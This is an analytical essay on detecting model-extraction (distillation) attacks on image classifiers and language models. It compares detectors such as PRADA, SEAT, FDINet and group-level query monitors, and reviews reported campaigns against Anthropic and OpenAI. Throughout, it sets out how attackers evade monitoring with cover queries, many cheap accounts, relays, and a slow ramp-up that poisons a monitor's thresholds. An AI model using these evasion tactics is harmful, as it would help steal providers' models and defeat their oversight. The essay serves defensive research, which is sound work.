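The attacker needs between 3 and 10 cover queries for each attack query. Juuti and colleagues call this a lower bound, because they chose suitable distances without making images that had them. When they tried to make such images from natural pictures with added noise, or from noise alone, PRADA still detected the attack. Searching for images that passed the test became too slow after about 50 images. But if an attacker found a way to make them, even the largest number of queries in the table would cost only $100 to $200 at the prices quoted in *Knockoff Nets*.

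PRADA mostly misses attacks that use natural photographs, and mixing in-domain queries into the attack makes little difference. *D-ADD* added CIFAR-10 pictures to a CIFAR-100 attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, so that they made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the queries. The distances between queries, which PRADA uses to detect attacks, looked much the same each time.

*D-ADD* also tested its own defence, which gives random labels to flagged queries, against attackers who spread a few in-domain images evenly among their other queries. The table gives the clones' accuracy in the tests with the most in-domain images.

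| Classifier | In-domain images | Mixed queries, no defence | Mixed queries, with *D-ADD* | In-domain images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 600 | 98.7% | 10.8% | 91.9% |
| Clothing | 600 | 81.0% | 13.7% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.4% | 27.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 61.7% | 14.0% | 33.2% |
| Flowers | 500 | 85.9% | 12.4% | 51.8% |

With the defence in place, every attacker tested would have done better to send only the in-domain images. This is good evidence that mixing in a few in-domain images does not defeat the detector. But these attackers had at most one in-domain image for every ten others, while the patient attacker on the bird service has 44 for every random photograph, so the tests provide little evidence about going slowly.

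*D-ADD* argues that short windows make it harder for an attacker to hide out-of-domain queries among in-domain ones. Suppose the attacker needs 10% of each window to be in-domain and repeatedly sends one in-domain image followed by nine others. A window of four queries often contains no in-domain image, so the service catches six of every ten queries. A window of ten always contains one, so the service catches none. This argument assumes that the attacker needs the same share of in-domain images whatever the window's length. If the service sets a new threshold for each length, the attacker should need a larger share in a longer window, because random variation matters less. In the paper's measurements, honest and attack scores separate more clearly as the window grows.

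Tests on text support the case for longer windows. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) found that when attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, their detector caught 1.2% of windows of 100 queries and 74.4% of windows of 1,500. When attack queries made up 10%, detection rose from 4.8% to 93.6% over the same range. The false-alarm rate per window stayed at or below 1.2%. They did not test shares below 5%, such as the patient attacker's 2.2% on the bird service.

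Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who chose queries closer to honest traffic while cloning a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% or 78%, depending on how the attacker chose. The clone's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%, so in this case the attacker became modestly harder to detect but got a clearly worse clone.

### When is cover free?

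On a service that charges per query, the attacker also pays for the queries used as cover. The 25-year attack on the bird service takes about 4.5 million queries, which would cost $4,500 to $9,100. The 100,000 random photographs alone would cost $100 to $200. A provider can raise the attacker's bill further by charging for queries it refuses to answer. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* (October 2026), Anthropic, which sells access to the Claude language models, now charges persistent abusers for refused queries and also caps their usage.

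An attacker pays nothing extra for cover traffic when other people want the answers, as when the attacker shares a company account. Similarly, the operator of an app that forwards customers' questions can keep the useful answers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* notes that if such an account's traffic matches that of ordinary users, no monitor that sees only queries can identify it. Cover traffic is also free under a fixed-price subscription, up to the usage limit.

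For cloning an image classifier, though, the pictures an attacker sends as cover may be more useful than the ones they hide. Hiding 100,000 random photographs takes 4.4 million bird pictures, and an attacker with even a small part of these could train a better clone on their labels than on the random photographs. The slow attack makes sense only if the attacker has few bird pictures and sends the same ones repeatedly. *D-ADD* suggests that a service could detect this by looking for too many queries with nearly identical features.

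Cover queries are more likely to be wasted when the target is a language model, because everyday questions teach a clone little about mathematics. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* trained a small model that could solve almost no school mathematics problems. The model gained 10.4 percentage points from 3,000 mathematics queries, but 2.8 points less when half the queries were cover. With 10,000 queries, it gained 15.9 points, but 3.8 points less with cover.

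A slow attacker also risks having the owner replace the model before the copy is finished. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges that the company attributes to the AI company MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. An attacker who wants the latest model that quickly is unlikely to take years to copy an old one.

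An attacker who needs only a few answers can spread the queries out without waiting long. Another small model in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* already had most of the mathematical skill and mainly needed to learn the answer format. It gained 9.8 points from 100 queries and nothing more from 900. At 11 attack queries a day, an account could collect those 100 answers in ten days.

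## What if the attack is spread over many accounts?

Sending 100,000 random photographs to the bird service at 11 a day per account takes about 25 years with one account, but just over nine days with 1,000. Each account has a 0.9% chance of setting off an alarm each day, so the whole attack sets off about 80 alarms. If the service closes each account as soon as it sets off an alarm, the attacker still has more than 900 left.

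Adding up evidence over time helps less against many accounts than against one. A sequential test tuned to this attacker takes about a week to flag an account, so it would catch many of the 1,000 accounts before they finished. But 2,000 accounts sending five photographs a day each could finish in ten days, and the test needs about 34 days to detect an account at that rate.

The price of an account then becomes the real defence. Suppose the service stops an account after answering q of its attack queries, and opening an account costs c. On top of the query fees, an attack of N queries costs

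c · N / q

An account that sends the bird service only random photographs reaches the daily limit of 59 flags after about 63 pictures, so sending 100,000 pictures would use up about 1,600 accounts. The anytime-valid test stops such an account after about ten queries, which would raise the number of accounts to about 10,000.

If an account costs a dollar, the attacker pays $1,600 or $10,000. If each account requires $100 in advance, the low end of the fee implied by Atli and colleagues' suggestion, the attacker pays $160,000 or $1 million, while the queries cost only $100 to $200. Honest customers pay the fee too, but only once. Asking for a phone number or an identity document works the same way, because the attacker needs a new one for every account.

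### What a detector adds to the bill

*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) detects attacks with a similarity encoder, a network that measures how alike two queries are. Zhao and colleagues explain that it relies on attack queries resembling one another in a different way from honest ones. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, attackers who adapt to SEAT need 3.8 to 16 times more accounts.

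An attacker who would otherwise need 100 accounts would therefore need between 380 and 1,600. Even 1,600 accounts are cheap at $1 each for a company that wants a valuable model, but at $100 each they cost $160,000. The multiplier is therefore useful mainly to a service that already makes accounts expensive.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, aim for an earlier alarm. For each class, the owner chooses anchors, which are training images that the classifier labels with high confidence. When a query x arrives and the classifier assigns it to class c, the detector measures how far its features are from those of every anchor in that class:

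d(l, j) = ‖F_l(x) − F_l(a_j)‖

Here F_l gives the features at layer l of the classifier, and a_j is the j-th anchor for class c. With five layers and 20 anchors, there are 100 distances per query. The owner trains a small network on in-domain and out-of-domain images to classify each query as one or the other from these distances. The service averages the results over a batch of 50 queries and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

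Judging queries one at a time, the network flagged up to 44% of an honest client's queries on traffic signs. With batches of 50, FDINet caught 80% to 100% of attack batches across six attacks on four classifiers, and it flagged at most 4.1% of honest batches. The highest false-alarm rates were on CIFAR-10. At 4.1% per batch, a customer who sends 500 queries a day, or ten batches, would set off an alarm about one day in three if the batches are independent.

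Yao and colleagues also tested SEAT. With batches of 50, it caught fewer than half of the attack batches in every test. With batches of 500, it caught 45% to 91%, except for two attacks on a face classifier, which it missed completely. They used the victim model, after some further training, as the similarity encoder, so the original version of SEAT may do better. Detecting attacks from smaller batches would force the attacker to use more accounts. An attack of 100,000 queries uses up 200 accounts if each is stopped after 500 queries, and 2,000 if each is stopped after 50.

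An owner should expect weaker detection than FDINet's results suggest, for two reasons. For three of the four classifiers, the owner's examples of outsiders came from the same image collections as the queries in the natural-image attacks, although the pictures were different. An attacker with some of the owner's training images could also alter queries to resemble the anchors, which on CIFAR-10 cut the detection of Knockoff Nets batches from 80% to between 32% and 51%.

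Cover queries also work against FDINet, but the attacker needs many of them. Yao and colleagues estimate that an attacker with 50,000 attack queries would need at least 75,000 to 241,000 honest-looking ones to avoid an alarm, which would make the whole attack 2.5 to 5.8 times as large. At one to two dollars per thousand queries, even the largest of these attacks would cost less than $600.

### Comparing accounts two at a time

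FDINet includes a separate test for colluding accounts, which are accounts that look separate but feed one attacker's transfer set. Queries from the same attack tend to have similar distances to the anchors, so the service can check whether two accounts' distances differ on average. It calculates

t = (m₁ − m₂) / (s · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the two averages, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of distance lists, and s measures how much the distances vary. From t it calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both accounts drew their queries from the same source. If the p-value is above 0.05, the service treats the two accounts as colluding.

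Yao and colleagues simulated 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 colluded, and report an accuracy above 91% for every attack. This figure is hard to interpret. If it covers all 4,950 pairs of clients, labeling every pair "not colluding" would be more accurate: even with 20 colluders, only 190 pairs collude, so the label would be right 96% of the time. The paper's formula can also be read as covering only pairs of colluders, in which case the accuracy leaves out any honest clients whom the test wrongly paired.

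A more basic problem is that the test treats the lack of a clear difference between accounts as evidence of collusion. With only a few queries from each account, almost no difference is clear, so unrelated accounts would appear to be colluding. The simulated clients sent 50,000 queries each, which is enough to reveal small differences, but an attacker who can send that many through one account has little need for a second. The test also confused Knockoff Nets with ActiveThief, another attack that used the same image collection, so it can link attackers who are working independently.

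The service also applies the pair test only to clients that the batch detector has already flagged. Attackers use many accounts so that each one looks ordinary, and accounts that look ordinary never get the pair test. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of customers, and a service with a million customers has about 500 billion pairs.

An earlier method, Extraction Monitor (2018), is meant to estimate how much a client or a group of colluding clients has learned. The service trains its own clone on their queries and checks how closely the clone agrees with the original. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, this gave low readings for two attacks with synthetic images, and high readings for honest clients too, because their in-domain queries are very informative.

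### Looking for a group

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (October 2026) looks for whole groups of accounts. It assumes that the service has tried and failed to link accounts through their payment details, devices and network addresses. The service still has the queries, but each account sends too few to look unusual.

The author, an independent researcher, tested this on WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat does not identify accounts, so the study treats each hashed IP address as one account. People in an office who share an address therefore count as one account, and a person whose address changes counts as several.

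For each attack test, the author replaced 50 honest accounts in one week's traffic with 50 colluding ones. Together these sent about 1,640 queries, or 33 each, which is typical for an account that week. In the main attack, the queries came from MetaMathQA, a dataset of generated mathematics problems. The monitor then worked as follows:

1. A language network converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries on similar topics get similar lists.
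2. The monitor combines an account's queries into a fingerprint. It chooses 300 random directions in the space of topics and, for each direction, turns every query into an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on the query's position. It then adds the arrows. If the account keeps returning to one topic, the arrows point the same way and their sum is long. If the topics vary, the arrows mostly cancel.
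3. The monitor subtracts the fingerprint that an ordinary account with the same number of queries would have had over the previous four weeks, and rescales the result by how much such fingerprints normally vary. This leaves a deviation y for each account. Popular topics no longer stand out.
4. After subtracting the week's average deviation, the monitor compares the directions of every two accounts' deviations. For accounts a and b, the similarity is R_ab = (y_a · y_b) / (|y_a| |y_b|), which is 1 if both deviate in exactly the same direction. The monitor sets each account's similarity to itself to zero.
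5. The monitor finds the weights w, with squares that add up to 1, that make the sum of R_ab · w_a · w_b over all pairs as large as possible. Accounts with large weights deviate together, and the monitor takes the fewest accounts that carry half of the total weight as its suspects.
6. The monitor scores how strongly the suspects' queries concentrate on a broad topic, compared with how much they repeat nearly identical text. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99% of past scores.

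In step 5, fifty accounts with a similarity of 0.5 to one another each get a sum of about 25. One person who asks only about chemistry homework gets a sum of zero, however unusual the questions, because the monitor has removed each account's similarity to itself.

The score in step 6 was based on the idea that generated datasets cover a topic without repetition, while groups of honest users repeat themselves a lot. The study's experiments contradicted this explanation. An early version of the monitor caught campaigns of human-written mathematics questions in 94% of the weeks used to develop it, compared with 79% for the generated problems. The monitor seems to respond to any group of accounts that turns to a topic that is rare in ordinary traffic.

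### The most coordinated group of honest users

Honest users sometimes act together too. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework before a deadline, and a company may send similar prompts from several accounts. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group will find one every week, even without an attack, so it can raise an alarm only when that group is more coordinated than the most coordinated honest groups. The study calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier.

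For some attacks, no monitor can get past this barrier. Suppose that a group of honest users behaves exactly like the attackers in a share π of weeks, and that the service accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. Even if every false alarm fell in a week with such a group, the monitor could raise an alarm in at most α/π of those weeks. An attack looks the same to the monitor, so

detection rate ≤ α / π

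If the students' homework looks exactly like the attack in one week out of ten, and the service accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no statistical test can detect the attack in more than 10% of weeks. To do better, the service would need another kind of evidence to separate the students from the attackers, such as how the accounts pay.

The study also measures how coordinated honest users are by comparing the largest possible sum from step 5 with the same sum after shuffling the queries among accounts, which removes any real coordination. The real sum was only 1.14 times the shuffled sum in the development weeks, but 2.22 times in later weeks of WildChat. A threshold that suits one period may therefore be wrong for another, and a paid service for businesses could be very different from either.

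### The test on 17 unseen weeks

The author had adjusted the monitor many times using the same 24 weeks of results, so the figures for those weeks were probably too good. The final test used 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, with every setting fixed beforehand. The author also wrote down predictions before each experiment and published the full list, in which 74 of 184 predictions failed. No outside body recorded when the predictions were written, but the number of failures is some evidence that the author did not choose only the flattering results.

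The table compares three versions. The first chooses suspects partly by how far each account deviates from ordinary traffic. The direction-based version follows the steps above. The several-group version also uses directions but scores up to 20 possible groups and keeps the highest score. An attack counts as detected only if the monitor raises an alarm when the attack is present but not on the same traffic without it.

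| Traffic | First version | Direction-based version | Several-group version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (false-alarm rate) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Mathematics dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics dataset, half cover queries | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' mathematics questions, half cover queries | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest model test from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
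| Honest model test from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

All three versions caught the undisguised mathematics campaign in most weeks. In the development weeks, a test that judged each account alone caught it at most 1% of the time. Examining the accounts together therefore revealed evidence that the single-account test missed. But this success depends on the campaign having a narrow topic. In the development weeks, the first version caught 62% of campaigns that used a dataset of programming tasks but only 1% of those that used Alpaca, a dataset of instructions on many subjects.

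Cover queries defeat the first version because they make each account's deviation smaller, but they change its direction much less. If an account that asks only about mathematics deviates by 10 units towards mathematics, one that asks about it half the time deviates by about 5 units in the same direction. Fifty such accounts therefore still resemble one another. The direction-based version caught between 50% and 57% of these disguised campaigns in three runs, 89% with another language network, and 96% when the author included less active accounts. The second network is closely related to the first, so it is not an independent check.

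The last two rows of the table show how often the monitor mistakes a company testing a model for a group of cloners. A company that uses ten accounts sets off the alarm as often as an attacker does.

Even when an alarm is correct, most of the attacking accounts go undetected. In the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts that the first version flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the colluders. In a campaign with 50 accounts, the service would find 6 to 15, and the attacker could replace them for whatever the service charges per account.

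An attacker could also influence which accounts the first version identifies. When five accounts sent the most distinctive queries, the monitor identified those five and none of the other 45. The direction-based version still identified about half of the others, because it doesn't use the size of each account's deviation.

The service can do much better if other evidence, such as shared payment details, has already identified some of the colluders. When it knew 30% of them, searching for accounts with similar deviations found 96% to 100% of the whole group. This result assumes that the service knows how many accounts the attacker has and sets its threshold with hindsight, so a real search would find fewer. Payment and network records still seem worth collecting, even if they expose only part of an attack.

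### Teaching the monitor that an attack is normal

In calibration poisoning, an attacker gradually shifts the monitor's baseline by adding queries to the past traffic that the service uses to set its thresholds. To measure how much this helps the attacker, the study simulated a campaign that grew steadily over the eight weeks before the test.

Once the campaign reached full size, the direction-based version caught it in 98% of cases if it had begun suddenly and 32% if it had grown gradually. Gradual growth reduced the several-group version's detection rate from 89% to zero. It reduced the first version's rate from 80% to 2% with a threshold based on all earlier weeks, and from 79% to 32% with one based on the last eight weeks.

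Keeping a longer history dilutes the problem less than one might expect. A threshold meant for a 1% false-alarm rate lies near the top of past scores, so attack scores can set it once they make up more than 1% of the history. One contaminated week is already about 3% of a 31-week history. Contaminated reference data made honest traffic look suspicious in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, but here it makes the attack look ordinary, which is harder to notice because no customer complains.

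An attacker who increases the query rate steadily over eight weeks sends only about half as many queries in that time as one who starts at the full rate. This delays the attack by roughly four weeks, which is small compared with the benefit of evading the monitor afterwards.

The service can keep an old set of reference traffic that later attacks cannot change. In the development weeks, this raised detection of the slowly growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The study recommends keeping both old and recent references and checking how the thresholds change. It describes the slow start as the most serious threat to every detector tested.

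### Fifty accounts among 100,000

The colluders in these tests made up 14% to 50% of the accounts. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 colluders would make up 0.05%. The 1,000 accounts that attack the bird service would make up 0.1% of its million customers.

The study found no detector that worked when colluders made up 2.5% or less of accounts. Some missed the attacks, and others raised too many false alarms. To find out why, the study combined accounts from different weeks into populations of up to 10,000 and kept the number of colluders at 50. The first version of the monitor detected every attack when colluders made up 20% of accounts and none at 0.5%, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The colluders still stood out at every population size when scored as a group, so the monitor failed because it selected the wrong accounts as suspects.

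The several-group version was designed to solve this. With thresholds chosen in hindsight, it found at least 93% of undisguised campaigns, even among 10,000 accounts. But a service has to choose its threshold in advance. The best threshold set in advance gave false alarms 5% of the time in populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, and caught only 3% to 10% of campaigns with cover queries. These test populations combined accounts from different weeks, which removes most of the coordination among honest users, so attacks may be harder to detect in real populations of this size.

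Dividing the customers into smaller populations does not solve the problem either, because it separates the colluders. In 352 tests with only one colluder in each small population, every detector failed. The 86% to 100% detection rates are therefore good evidence that examining accounts as a group can expose an attack hidden in the individual accounts, but they provide little evidence about whether a large provider could find a real attack this way.

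### What do undetected attackers learn?

Evading the monitor is little use to an attacker who learns nothing from the answers. The study therefore compared the other campaigns with the undisguised one, which raised a small model's score on school mathematics by 10.4 points after 3,000 queries.

The campaign of real users' mathematics questions, half of them replaced by cover queries, escaped detection but added only 2.2 points. Another language model then rewrote problems from the dataset in the style of WildChat users. Only 395 of 5,000 rewrites looked enough like real messages to pass a classifier. A campaign of rewrites chosen to match real questions as closely as possible escaped every detector and added 4.4 points. This was 42% of the undisguised campaign's gain, the highest share that any undetected campaign kept.

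The limit seems to come from a shortage of questions that are both useful and typical of honest users. The best undetected campaign was equivalent to only about 151 different questions. The questions in the study were written by a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a better writer might produce many more. An attacker who can forward real customers' requests does not face this shortage.

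The 42% is also rough because it comes from one small student model, one set of 400 test problems and two training runs. The gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems. The answers came from existing datasets and logs, not from a model under attack. Making the queries look natural barely reduces the gain when the student already has most of the skill. The model that gained 9.8 points from 100 queries still gained 9.3 when the queries looked natural.

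### Throttling at random times

All of these monitors compare present traffic with past traffic, which changes over time and may contain attacks. The study proposes a test that avoids this problem. The service throttles a group of suspected accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watches a second group. If the second group sends more queries in those weeks, the two groups are probably sharing work.

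Suppose the service tosses a coin at the start of each of 12 weeks to decide whether to throttle the suspects. Leaving out the two schedules in which every week is the same, there are

2¹² − 2 = 4,094

possible schedules. At the end, the service calculates how much busier the second group was in throttled weeks than in other weeks. It then repeats the calculation on the same traffic for every schedule that it could have used. If the groups are unconnected, the real schedule is no more likely than any other to give a large difference. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the service would need the real schedule to rank among the top 40.

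The test works regardless of changes in honest traffic, because coin tosses decide which weeks are slow. Even an attacker who has spent months making an attack look normal cannot know the tosses in advance. In 120 simulated runs with no connection between the groups, the test raised one false alarm.

The attacker then has to either risk exposure or lose capacity. In the simulations where the service had found about half of the colluders, moving their work to the other accounts exposed the campaign in every run. Campaigns that did not move the work lost 40% of their capacity. The test adds nothing when the first group already contains all the colluders, because no other accounts are left to take over their work.

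Honest companies also move work to other accounts when one slows down. A simulated team of 20 accounts that did so set off the test in 82% to 98% of runs. At the accuracy the study measured in populations of several thousand, the service would also slow down about 16 to 42 honest accounts for each attack it detected. The test takes 12 weeks, and a campaign of the size in the study could collect nearly 20,000 answers in that time. Throttling for days at a time would presumably give a result sooner, but the counts would vary more from one period to the next, and a cautious attacker could wait before moving any work.

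## Does this work for general-purpose language models?

Hardly any text is clearly outside the domain of a general-purpose language model. The bird service can treat a photograph of a ladder as suspicious because its owner built it for birds, but a general-purpose language model answers questions about ladders, birds, tax law and computer code, and its owner hopes customers will find more uses for it. A cloner who wants to copy its skill at mathematics sends mathematics questions, just as thousands of students do.

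Scores for single queries are therefore of little use. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the test for windows of 1,500 text queries, also tried older detectors on one query at a time. Mahalanobis distance separated cloning queries from legitimate ones with an AUROC of 70.1%. DATE, a detector of unusual text, scored 49.5%, which is no better than guessing.

The mix of queries can still reveal a cloner. One mathematics question is normal, but an account that sends almost nothing else differs from usual traffic. Detectors for language models therefore compare a series of queries with what customers usually send. An alarm means only that the mix is unusual, and honest customers can send unusual mixes too.

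Companies that sell language models call cloning "distillation", a term that covers any training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic points out that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to companies distilling someone else's model without permission.

### Comparing a window with usual traffic

Liu and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure behind VarDetect, but calculate it from similarities between pairs of queries. A language network turns each query into a list of numbers. The similarity of two queries x and y is

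k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical queries and falls towards 0 as they grow less alike. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and the detector averages over four values of σ so that no single choice matters much. The discrepancy is then

MMD² = (average k within the window) + (average k within past traffic) − 2 · (average k between the two)

Suppose two queries from past traffic have an average similarity of 0.30. If the window holds ordinary queries, their average similarity to one another and to past traffic is also about 0.30, so the discrepancy is about 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. If the window holds only mathematics problems, their average similarity to one another might be higher, say 0.50, and their average similarity to past traffic lower, say 0.25. The discrepancy is then 0.50 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

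The service makes 1,000 comparisons between pairs of honest windows and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. It then compares each new window with 20 samples of past traffic and raises an alarm if the average discrepancy is above the threshold. The measured false alarm rate on honest windows is 0.3%, lower than the roughly 5% one would expect, probably because an average over 20 samples varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

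Queries from honest users quickly weaken the signal. If attack queries make up a share ρ of the window, they move its average features only ρ times as far from past traffic as a window of only attack queries would. The discrepancy is a squared distance, so it shrinks by a factor of ρ². At a 5% share, the 0.30 in the example falls to 0.00075. Random variation in the discrepancy is roughly proportional to 1/n for a window of n queries, so an attack is detectable only when ρ² is larger than some multiple of 1/n. The number of attack queries that can go undetected in a window, ρn, therefore grows with √n, as it did for flags on the bird service.

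The table shows the share of 1,500-query windows that four of the detectors each flagged, averaged over 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic. Liu and colleagues adapted the three older methods to text.

| Detector | Honest windows | 5% attack queries | 10% attack queries | Only attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
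| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it flagged one in seven honest windows. The discrepancy test had by far the fewest false alarms. Its results at a 5% share varied somewhat with the language network, from 52% to 72% across the five tested.

However, most of these tests involved services with a specific domain. For three of the four attack methods, the honest queries came from datasets for particular tasks, such as judging film reviews, sorting news stories or recognising hate speech. The attackers sent Wikipedia text or reading-comprehension prompts, which are easy to distinguish from film reviews. Only the test of the attack on medical knowledge used chat messages as honest queries, and those were all about medicine. On a general chat log, the same kind of test raised many false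 alarms, and *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* found that it caught only 1% of campaigns that sent instructions on many subjects.

### A benchmark across the stages of cloning

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, from October 2026, tests ten defences at the stage where each one acts. Three detectors check queries before the model answers. Six methods change the answers, either to make them less useful for training or to leave a detectable mark in any clone. The tenth checks finished models for signs of copying.

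The detectors were tested against two attacks of 1,000 queries each. SeqKD takes its prompts from a fixed pool. Four fifths of the pool are real messages to chatbots, and the rest are questions from public datasets. QEDKS starts with three questions and generates the others from templates and as follow-ups to the model's answers. Each detector classified queries in batches of 50, using a threshold based on 16 batches of honest queries.

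| Detector | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

Four honest batches are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged half of all honest batches would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of these four.

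The detection figures are more informative. Two detectors flagged the generated questions every time, but all three missed almost all of an attack made up mostly of real people's messages. Two of the benchmark's seven authors also developed the discrepancy test for query traffic, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. A window of 1,500 queries might work better than one of 50, but only if SeqKD's mix of prompts differs from what customers send.

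Using natural prompts does not clearly put an attacker at a disadvantage. When the target was Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public weights, the SeqKD clone averaged 61.1% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the QEDKS clone averaged 59.1%. With a different target and starting model, the SeqKD clone averaged 57.6% and the QEDKS clone 63.3%. But the SeqKD clone of Llama scored nearly the same after 100 queries (60.7%) as after 10,000 (60.5%). Most of its ability probably came from the attacker's starting model, so the benchmark is better evidence of what detectors notice than of how much cloning they prevent.

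The check on finished models did worse than guessing. It should score clones higher than unrelated models, but did so in only 2 of 12 comparisons. An owner who misses an attack in the traffic therefore cannot rely on the check to recognise the clone afterwards.

### Thousands of accounts, few requests each

Providers have records that these detectors do not use, such as payments and network addresses. Most of what is known about how providers use these records comes from their own unaudited reports.

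In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and the rest to MiniMax. According to Anthropic, the prompts were unusual in their volume, structure and focus. One prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, would look harmless alone, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

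The prompts suggested what the accounts were doing, but Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies to judge who was behind them. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted that company's published product plans.

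Anthropic responded with classifiers for suspicious traffic, tools for finding coordinated accounts, and stricter checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which attackers had often used to gain access. It also began sharing technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

Other accusations followed the same pattern. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

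On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the text that a model writes while working through a task. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that on 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted a known extraction pattern. OpenAI then searched for related prompts, found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had stopped the whole campaign by 28 July.

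OpenAI used a recognisable kind of request to find more accounts. It banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and extended its monitoring to related networks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI now checks answers as it sends them and holds back any that might expose hidden reasoning. The company did not say how many of the attempts succeeded.

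The table compares the average traffic per account in three of the reported campaigns, including one from Anthropic's September threat report.

| Reported campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported by Anthropic in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Ten days of relayed requests, reported by Anthropic in September | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
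| Two days in July, reported by OpenAI | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

A per-user detector would have had very few queries per account to analyze in the last two cases. At 56 requests in ten days, an account takes about nine days to fill one of the benchmark's 50-query batches and nearly nine months to fill a window of 1,500. Some accounts may have been much busier than average, but an attacker with thousands of accounts doesn't need busy ones.

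### Relays

A relay forwards other people's requests to a model and passes back the answers. Some relays only resell access. Anthropic's February report describes one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests and replaced each account as soon as Anthropic banned it.

The September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI: September 2026*, describes a rival relaying its own customers' requests to Claude. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of these requests in ten days. The report also says that Moonshot saved data from which it could later recover Claude's full reasoning. The Tribune adds an example from Anthropic's October post, in which a request to Moonshot's Kimi models for an analysis of surveillance footage ended up with Claude. The request was linked to China's People's Liberation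 Army.

If this description is right, comparing the queries with usual traffic is unlikely to detect the cloning, because real people wrote the questions. The traffic might still differ from Anthropic's usual mix, for example if far more of it was in Chinese, but an alarm based on that difference would also flag honest Chinese-speaking customers. The accounts had their operator in common. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* (October 2026) says that Anthropic links accounts by their payment methods, the rhythm of their requests, and repeated or similar wording.

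### Protecting the reasoning instead

Anthropic's newest measures mainly limit what attackers can obtain from its models. A model's reasoning is more useful for training a clone than its final answer, because it includes the steps that lead to the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that attackers tried to make models reveal this reasoning. Customers' software may have to carry it from one request to the next in encrypted form.

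On 12 October 2026, Anthropic claimed that its safeguards had cut the reasoning data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%, as The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports. The safeguards have three parts:

- Anthropic limits where reasoning can go. According to KultureGeek, API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer change certain parts of an earlier conversation with two of the newest Claude models. Older models with weaker protection cannot read the newer models' reasoning, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning it produced.
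- A classifier with two stages blocks requests that try to extract reasoning, directly or indirectly.
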